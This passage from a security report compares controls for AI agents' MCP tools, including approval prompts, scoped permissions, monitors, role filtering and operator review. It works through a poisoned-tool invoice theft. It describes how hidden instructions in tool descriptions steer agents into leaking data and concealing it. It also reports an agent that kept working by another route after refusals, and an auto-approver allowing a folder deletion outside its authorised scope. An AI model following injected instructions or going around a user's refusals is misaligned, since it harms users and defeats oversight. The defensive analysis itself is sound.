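The group with rules received fewer prompts than the group that decided everything, but blocked fewer of the extra actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and they usually approved when prompted. Of the 148 extra actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 and "allow" rules let through the other 15. A "never" rule for private data would have blocked two extra actions and no necessary ones, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it.

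Some of the extra actions were hardly harmful, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the first group approved. Excluding that call lowers the approval rates when asked to about 32%, 40% and 61%, but doesn't change the order of the groups. The rules group's high rate is also partly due to selection, because participants who chose "never" for a category didn't receive prompts about it. Yan recruited some of that group later, without random assignment, but the original random sample gave a similar result. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the rules group and the first group remained reliable.

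Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so an operator can't judge an approval system by asking users whether they feel in control.

YoloFS, a system by Zhong and colleagues, reduces approval prompts by moving most of the review to the end of the task. It keeps an agent's file changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, so the user reviews what changed instead of trying to predict it from a command. During the task, YoloFS prompts the user only when the agent tries to access a sensitive file, and the prompt names that file. If a harmless-looking build command tries to read an SSH key, for example, the user sees the key's path.

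In 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents using YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, they succeeded as often as agents without YoloFS and interrupted the user less. Delayed review suits changes to files, but it can't retrieve an email or a password that has already left the computer, so the user still has to make the right decision about those beforehand.

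### Reusable permissions with limits

An "always allow" button also reduces prompts, but it often covers too much. A user who lets a file-search tool look through a sales folder may also have let it search the rest of the computer. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConLeash, which offers narrower permissions. It classifies each call by where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the call does. The user might then allow searches only within the sales folder, and ConLeash prompts the user again when the agent tries to search elsewhere.

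Sixteen people each completed three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary buttons. Before the test, only three of them said they read prompts carefully, and 13 had used "always allow" just to make prompts stop. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary buttons. ConLeash let 41.9% of calls through under permissions they had already given. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference.

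The study doesn't report how often people approved harmful requests with either system. A narrow permission limits the damage from one careless approval, but users can be just as careless when ConLeash prompts them to widen it. People's preference for ConLeash is weak evidence that it protects them, given how safe Yan's participants felt with the least protective design.

ConLeash also let participants state absolute limits in ordinary language, such as never sending a tax form to anyone. It enforced 45 of the 48 limits and failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos". An absolute limit has an advantage over a permission because no later click can override it.

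Li and colleagues exclude malicious MCP servers from their threat model. This matters because a language model classifies each call partly from the publisher's specification of the tool, and a poisoned specification might persuade it that a dangerous call is harmless. (The classification also takes 4.69 seconds per call. The 8.2 milliseconds in the paper's abstract covers only the rule check that follows.)

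Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, built a system that predicts what a user would decide. They asked 205 people about sharing data in various situations, and the system predicted the answers with 85.1% accuracy, so it was wrong about once in seven decisions. Even perfect predictions would reproduce the user's mistakes, and Wu and colleagues found that people often share too much or too little. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as preferences, because people may approve only out of fatigue or to meet a deadline. In the group with rules in Yan's study, people approved 17 of 23 requests to read private messages, so a system trained on their answers would probably have learned to let the assistant read them.

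### Automated review

In Yan's second group, a language model reviewed 18 actions and referred ten to the participants, including all seven extra ones. The participants approved 46% of the extra actions, and about 97% of the necessary actions went ahead. If the system had instead refused all ten referred actions, it would have blocked every extra action, but also three of the 11 necessary ones. Letting people decide therefore preserved more useful work but gave less protection.

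Automated review looked much worse when Li and colleagues replayed 50 real working sessions through Claude Code's Auto mode, in which a model decides whether a tool call can run without the user's approval. Of the 1,435 calls in those sessions, the researchers counted 291 that went beyond what the user had previously allowed. Auto mode stopped six of these, and ConLeash caught 278.

The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers used ConLeash's own definition of a boundary to decide which calls counted. They acknowledge that Auto mode has a different job, which is to look for operations that are dangerous in themselves. One call in five crossed a boundary in these everyday sessions, and most of those calls were presumably harmless, so prompting the user about all of them will still produce many prompts. But Auto mode also approved the deletion of a folder in a project the user hadn't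 authorised the agent to change. That can be a serious mistake even though deleting a folder is an ordinary operation.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether the monitor behind their best prompt could block calls by itself. The monitor records what the agent does, tracks which files came from which data, and compares each proposed action with the user's restriction. Two agents on small language models carried out harmful actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attacks without the monitor, and in 6 and 7 with it. Each agent also completed four fewer of 120 harmless tasks when the monitor was on. The reduction in harmful actions was larger than any prompt achieved with people, although the tests differed.

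The monitor needs a clear restriction from the user and a complete record of events. When the researchers removed part of the record, the agent completed only 76.7% of harmless tasks, because the monitor blocked anything it couldn't assess. A poisoned server leaves a worse gap in the record, because a monitor that sees only calls and replies can't tell what the server's code does between them. Neither can a person who reads the monitor's summary.

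### Attacks aimed at the approver

An attacker can also get past approval by manipulating the person directly. The ClawHavoc skills included a false installation step that users carried out themselves, outside the host, where no approval prompt could appear. The step also resembled the installations that developers carry out every week. On a company's computers, the operator can prevent users from installing software themselves, and reject any skill that tells a person to run a command from an unfamiliar source.

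Attackers can also deceive the user through the agent. Invariant Labs' poisoned descriptions told the model not to mention what it was doing, so asking the agent to explain itself wouldn't have helped. Hossain and colleagues cite research in which people rarely noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them. The approval prompt in their system takes the tool, the file and the recipient from an independent record instead of the agent's account, and the system checks again if any of these change after approval. Without that check, a user could approve one action and the host could run another, much as Cursor ran a server command that had been replaced after approval.

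A refusal may not end the matter either. One of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from Codex. The agent then stopped asking but carried on, and he or she couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Agents normally look for another way when a route is closed, and an attacker could exploit this by having the agent repeat a harmful request in different forms. If a user approved each attempt with the 24.2% probability from the best prompt, and each decision were independent, five attempts would succeed about 75% of the time:

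1 − (1 − 0.242)⁵ ≈ 0.75

A real user would probably become suspicious or tired. Rather than rely on either reaction, hosts could pause the task after two or three refusals and ask what the user wants to rule out.

### From single calls to configuration

An operator who reviews a server works under better conditions than the people in these studies. Yan's first group spent about eight seconds on each action, while an operator can spend an afternoon on `get_rate`, contact its publisher and run it in isolation. Fatigue should also matter less when decisions are rare, provided the operator freezes each installation. Otherwise the operator would soon be like a developer clicking through prompts.

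The material is longer, though. The 45 real servers in MCPTox had about eight tools each, and a person can read eight descriptions in a few minutes. Corelight's server had 69 packages, which nobody will read line by line. It makes sense for the operator to read the descriptions and judge the requested access, and to leave most of the code to scanners and test runs. These have high error rates, but fatigue doesn't affect them.

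More time doesn't help an operator when nothing in the text looks suspicious. In the ranking test by Dai and colleagues, people found the manipulative description hardly more suspicious than the honest one. An operator would be much more likely to spot the attack in Invariant Labs' addition tool, provided the host displays the full description, because an instruction to read an SSH key stands out in text about arithmetic.

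Showing relevant facts should also help operators, because they too have to connect information from different places. When a tool changes, the most useful display is the difference from the approved version. In postmark-mcp, that was one added line with an unfamiliar email domain, which a reviewer could easily have missed when reading the whole package. An attacker can still hide such a line in a large update, so an operator should be slower to approve large updates than small ones. The display should also include the requesting team's stated purpose for the tool. Unlike a user approving a single call, who knows what the task is, an operator has only that statement to compare with the tool's access.

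An operator with doubts about a tool may admit it on the condition that users confirm every call. Yan's results suggest that this is a mistake. It passes the decision to users, who have less time and can't see the tool's description or code. Refusing the tool is safer if the operator wouldn't trust it without those confirmations.

Operators also face the problem that attacks are rare. Someone who has approved 200 safe tools will expect the next one to be safe, and the team that requested it will be waiting. A company can test its review process by occasionally submitting a harmless tool with a planted fault, such as an unexplained argument or an extra recipient. Counting the faults its own operators miss would be more informative than relying on rates measured on volunteers in a simulation.

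## The two controls applied to the same attacks

Per-role filtering and operator approval are easier to compare when applied to the same attack. Microsoft described a suitable one in June 2026, in which a poisoned tool steals invoices from a finance team. Microsoft calls it an attack pattern, names no victim and gives no dates or losses, so the case is best read as a constructed example. Microsoft also says attackers used similar techniques against a growing range of company agents in 2026, but doesn't describe those attacks.

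### The invoice case

A finance team builds an agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio to help its analysts with suppliers' invoices. The agent has a database tool that holds the list of approved suppliers, an email tool, and a third-party MCP server that checks bank details against an outside database. The team's own service owner reviews and approves the third-party server, and nobody does a separate security review.

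Later, a developer updates the third-party server. The tool keeps its name and the summary that people see, but the description given to the model now contains an instruction hidden in what looks like formatting advice. The instruction tells the agent to fetch the last thirty unpaid invoices, summarise them and include the result in its call to the tool, supposedly to help detect fraud. The new description takes effect without anyone's approval.

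An analyst then asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent fetches the thirty invoices and passes the summary to the checking tool. The server replies that the bank details are valid and forwards the summary to the attacker, while the analyst sees a normal answer. Microsoft notes that the default settings may raise no alert, because each step was allowed. The operator had approved the tool, the database query used the analyst's permissions, and the call went to a permitted server.

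### What each control does in this case

Role filtering alone doesn't stop the theft. All three tools belong to the finance role, so the filter passes on the changed description and allows every call. Microsoft advises operators to turn off the "Allow all" setting and enable only the tools an agent needs, but this agent needs all three. The filter does keep the changed description away from agents in other departments, but that doesn't protect the invoices, which are in finance.

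A narrower role would help more. The operator could give the checking tool to a separate agent that receives one account number at a time and can't fetch invoices. The finance agent would then never read the poisoned description. But it would still read the checking agent's replies, and if one of them contained a request for thirty invoices and the finance agent acted on it, the attack would work again.

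Re-approval on change would hold the new description for review before the model read it. The check has to compare the full descriptions, since the tool's name and public summary stayed the same. A reviewer who saw only the changed lines would have a good chance of noticing that a tool for checking bank details now collects unpaid invoices. However, if the same service owner reviewed the change while analysts were waiting for the tool, the owner might still accept it because of the claim about fraud detection.

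During the review, the team would have no automatic bank checks. It is safer to stop the tool and have someone confirm new bank details by telephone than for the host to keep the tool running with the old description. The old description would remove the hidden instruction, but whoever changed the description probably also controls the server, which would go on receiving suppliers' bank details.

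Microsoft also recommends several of its own security products. Prompt Shields can inspect a tool's description for commands that don't belong in documentation, but legitimate descriptions contain commands too, as the one for `add_entry` did. Defender for Cloud Apps reports when an agent starts contacting new outside addresses, but it would miss this attack because the agent contacts only the approved server, which then forwards the data. Blocking the agent's traffic to unknown addresses would fail for the same reason.

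Inspecting the contents of the call is more promising. Microsoft says its data loss prevention software, which looks for sensitive outgoing data, can read a tool call's arguments and block the call. CrowdStrike's *How Agentic Tool Chain Attacks Threaten AI Agent Security*, a post by a security vendor, warns that traditional software of this kind may miss such a theft because it looks like a normal tool call. Both can be right, because a tool that checks bank details has to receive them, and a rule against sending account numbers would make it useless.

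A rule that fits the tool would work better, such as one that allows only one supplier per call and no fields beyond the approved schema. It would allow ordinary checks and block the summary of thirty invoices. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), likewise recommends validating every call against a defined schema and expected ranges, and looking for excessively large arguments.

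### Four variations

Small changes to the case make a large difference to which control works.

| Attack | Per-role filtering | Operator approval | What else is needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The description changes after approval (Microsoft's case) | Protects other roles, but not finance | Holds the change for review | Limits on the contents of calls; logs of arguments |
| Only the remote code changes | Limits which agents send data to the server | Finds nothing to compare | Sending less data; a separate check of bank details; logs of arguments |
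| The poisoned tool belongs to another role | Keeps its description away from the finance agent | Can catch it at first review or when it changes | Limits on requests between agents |
| The tool was harmful at first approval | Protects other roles, but not finance | Helps only if the first review finds the harm | Trials with invented data; limits on the contents of calls; logs |
| A local server reads the invoice files directly | Does nothing if the host still starts the server | Stops a changed program if the host checks it before starting it | A sandbox; limits on outbound traffic; system and network logs |

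If only the remote code changes, the finance agent keeps sending bank details to a server that now passes them on. The company can still control what the agent sends. A call with only a supplier's name and account number reveals much less than one with the whole invoice.

In this variation, the server could also report an attacker's bank account as valid, and the company might then pay a genuine invoice to the wrong account. This may be worse than stealing data. No unusual data would leave the company, so inspecting outgoing calls wouldn't help. Microsoft says account changes should require a person's approval, but a person who relied on the tool's answer would approve this one. They would have to confirm the account another way, for example by calling the supplier on a number the company already had.

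Filtering is most useful when the poisoned tool belongs to a different role from the one whose data the attack targets. Suppose the marketing department's survey tool contains the hidden instruction about invoices. Only marketing agents load its description, and they can't access the invoices unless they can get the finance agent to fetch them.

The NSA describes a demonstration by Invariant Labs in which either control could have helped. An agent was connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server presented a harmless instruction at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use. The agent then leaked the user's WhatsApp messages without asking. Filtering by role could have kept the malicious tool away from the agent that read messages, unless that agent's role needed both servers. Comparing the tool's description with the approved one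 at every load would have found the switched instruction.

If the tool was already harmful when first approved, pinning keeps the harmful version in place. A reviewer who read the whole description could still find the request for thirty invoices, but couldn't detect harm in remote code that way. To test for it, the operator could try the tool with invented invoices, including one with an email address used nowhere else. A message to that address would be strong evidence that the data had leaked, though the absence of one would prove little because the attacker might not use the data for months.

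Checks on tool calls miss a local server that reads files directly. The NSA recommends confining each tool with operating system features such as AppArmor on Linux or AppContainers on Windows. It also advises sending outbound traffic through a proxy that permits only specific addresses and access methods. The proxy is more useful here than in Microsoft's original case, because the stolen files have to leave from the company's own network. But if the publisher owns one of the permitted addresses, the server can send the files there, so the sandbox also has to stop the server from reading those files.

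MITRE advises building a sandbox from a clean image before each run, which removes anything the program left behind during the previous run. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a post by the security vendor Sophos, points out that a sandbox does not protect against abuse of the tools and credentials an agent needs for its job. Sandboxing the checking server would therefore not stop Microsoft's original attack, in which the agent itself hands over the invoices.

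Logs don't stop any of these attacks, but they can help the company respond. The NSA recommends recording the exact arguments of every call, the identities involved and, where feasible, hashes of the results. In Microsoft's case, that record would show which invoices had leaked, so the company could warn those suppliers about fraudulent payment requests. For the local server, an investigator would need records of file access and network traffic instead.

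### How the controls depend on each other

A filter needs someone to decide which tools each role gets, and the operator should make that decision when approving each tool. Approval also ties the tool names in the filter's rules to specific versions. If a rule lets finance agents use the bank checker but doesn't tie that name to an approved version, the publisher can change the tool completely and finance agents will still have access to it.

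Approval depends on filtering too. Without a filter, approving the checker for the finance team would show its description to every agent that uses the same list of tools. Filtering also makes the reviewer's decision easier, because they only have to judge whether the checker is safe for an agent that reads unpaid invoices, not whether it is safe in general.

The NSA suggests grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle. Publicly available tools can work with public data such as weather reports, while a company separately controls access to tools that handle financial or health records. Reviewers could then focus on the sensitive groups. But the NSA warns that a company may deploy a simple weather server without restrictions and later use it with sensitive data about the people or equipment at a location. Moving a tool to a new role should therefore require a new approval, even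 if the tool hasn't changed.

A rough calculation shows what the company gains by combining the controls. Suppose reviewers miss one poisoned tool in four, and the filter shows each approved tool to a fifth of the company's agents. (Both figures are invented.) On average, a poisoned tool submitted for approval would then reach 5% of the agents:

0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05

The average would be 25% with review alone and 20% with the filter alone. The calculation assumes that poisoned tools that pass review are available to no more roles than other tools. If they were all available to every role, the average would return to 25%, and the filter would add no protection.

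### Failures that affect both

When one administrator both approves tools and assigns them to roles, a publisher who persuades that person that a tool is harmless and useful to everyone gets past both controls. So does an attacker who takes over the administrator's account. In Microsoft's case, the reviewer belonged to the team that wanted the tool. A company could have one person review the tool's contents and another, who is responsible for the data, decide which roles may use it. A small company may not have enough staff to do this for every tool, but it could require a second person for roles that handle private data.

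Tools that share a name can also defeat both controls. The NSA reports that MCP clients often can't specify a unique identifier for each tool, so an outside tool may take the place of a trusted one with the same name. If the filter and the approval record identify tools only by name, both will treat the outside tool as approved.

Both controls also depend on agents going through the host or proxy that enforces them. An analyst who installs another agent and connects it directly to an MCP server avoids both. The NSA advises companies to scan their networks for unauthorised MCP servers and to repeat the scans regularly, because servers can change ports. A scan may miss a connection to a remote server, but an outbound proxy could block it.

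MCP does little to prevent these failures. According to the NSA, it has no way for a client and server to exchange role-based permissions when they connect, and its documentation states that the protocol can't enforce its own security principles. Operators therefore have to build both controls around the protocol or buy products that provide them.

### What official guidance recommends

MITRE's ATLAS has four mitigations that concern agents' permissions and human approval. None of them would have reliably stopped Microsoft's attack.

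| ATLAS mitigation | What it recommends | Effect in the invoice case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AML.M0026, Privileged AI Agent Permissions Configuration | Give privileged agents only the access their tasks require, for example through role-based controls | Limits the attack to the finance role |
| AML.M0027, Single-User AI Agent Permissions Configuration | Don't give an agent acting for a user more access than the user has | None, because the query already used the analyst's permissions |
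| AML.M0028, AI Agent Tools Permissions Configuration | Give shared tools the permissions and restrictions of the agent that calls them | Little, because the finance agent may read the invoices |
| AML.M0029, Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions | Have a person approve an agent's actions, with more oversight when the consequences are serious | Might help if the analyst sees the added summary |

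AML.M0029 covers what an agent does, not which tools it has, so it is closer to per-call approval than to operator approval. None of the four mitigations includes a new approval when a tool changes. In a separate mitigation, AML.M0014, MITRE advises verifying the checksums of AI artifacts to detect modified files. That suits skills and local packages, but MITRE doesn't mention descriptions that a remote server supplies. MITRE also says that systems with significant consequences may need approval from several people in different organisations. Companies could sensibly apply a version of that advice to tool approvals.

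In May 2026, ATLAS listed no mitigations for its technique on poisoned tools, AML.T0011.002, according to *Poisoned AI Agent Tool*, a page on PromptRiskDB, which republishes the catalogue. PromptRiskDB's *Privileged AI Agent Permissions Configuration* shows that ATLAS did list the mitigation AML.M0026 for AML.T0053, which covers an attacker's use of the agent's tools. The reason given was that access controls limit the abuse "if the agent is compromised". PromptRiskDB also lists AML.M0028 as a mitigation for AML.T0053. ATLAS thus presented permissions as a way to limit the damage after an attack had taken effect.

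MITRE rewrote the techniques on poisoned tools in July, but the wording of these four mitigations dates from December 2025 and doesn't mention poisoned tools. ATLAS records its links separately from the wording, so MITRE may have added some since May. In August, D3FEND, a companion catalogue of defences from MITRE, had not yet defined any artifacts for AI Agent Tool Poisoning. Artifacts are the files, network traffic and other objects that D3FEND uses to match attacks with defences.

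OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Microsoft places the invoice case under two of the entries, ASI02 (Tool Misuse) and ASI04 (Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities). Filtering mainly addresses the first and approval the second. A company should handle the two risks together, since in this case the agent misused its database tool only because an outside supplier had changed a description.

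The NSA's May 2026 guidance says that even when a system requires approval, a trusted MCP server can often gain new capabilities or access to new data without another approval, and that users often don't know about the change. This is the weakness behind Microsoft's case. The guidance's recommendations address it mostly indirectly, and include keeping an inventory of tools and their versions and being cautious about automatic tool discovery unless the system checks a tool's origin or authorisation. For agents in general, the NSA refers readers to *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which Australia's cyber security centre hosts.

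Microsoft addresses changes more directly. It recommends treating a tool's description like a system prompt, reviewing every update to the descriptions that critical agents use, and requiring a documented owner for each third-party server. The NSA's advice to prefer a local MCP server for private data would have affected the invoice case earlier, when the team chose the tool. The finance team could have run the checker in a sandbox and sent only the account details to the outside database, which would have kept the invoices off the publisher's server.
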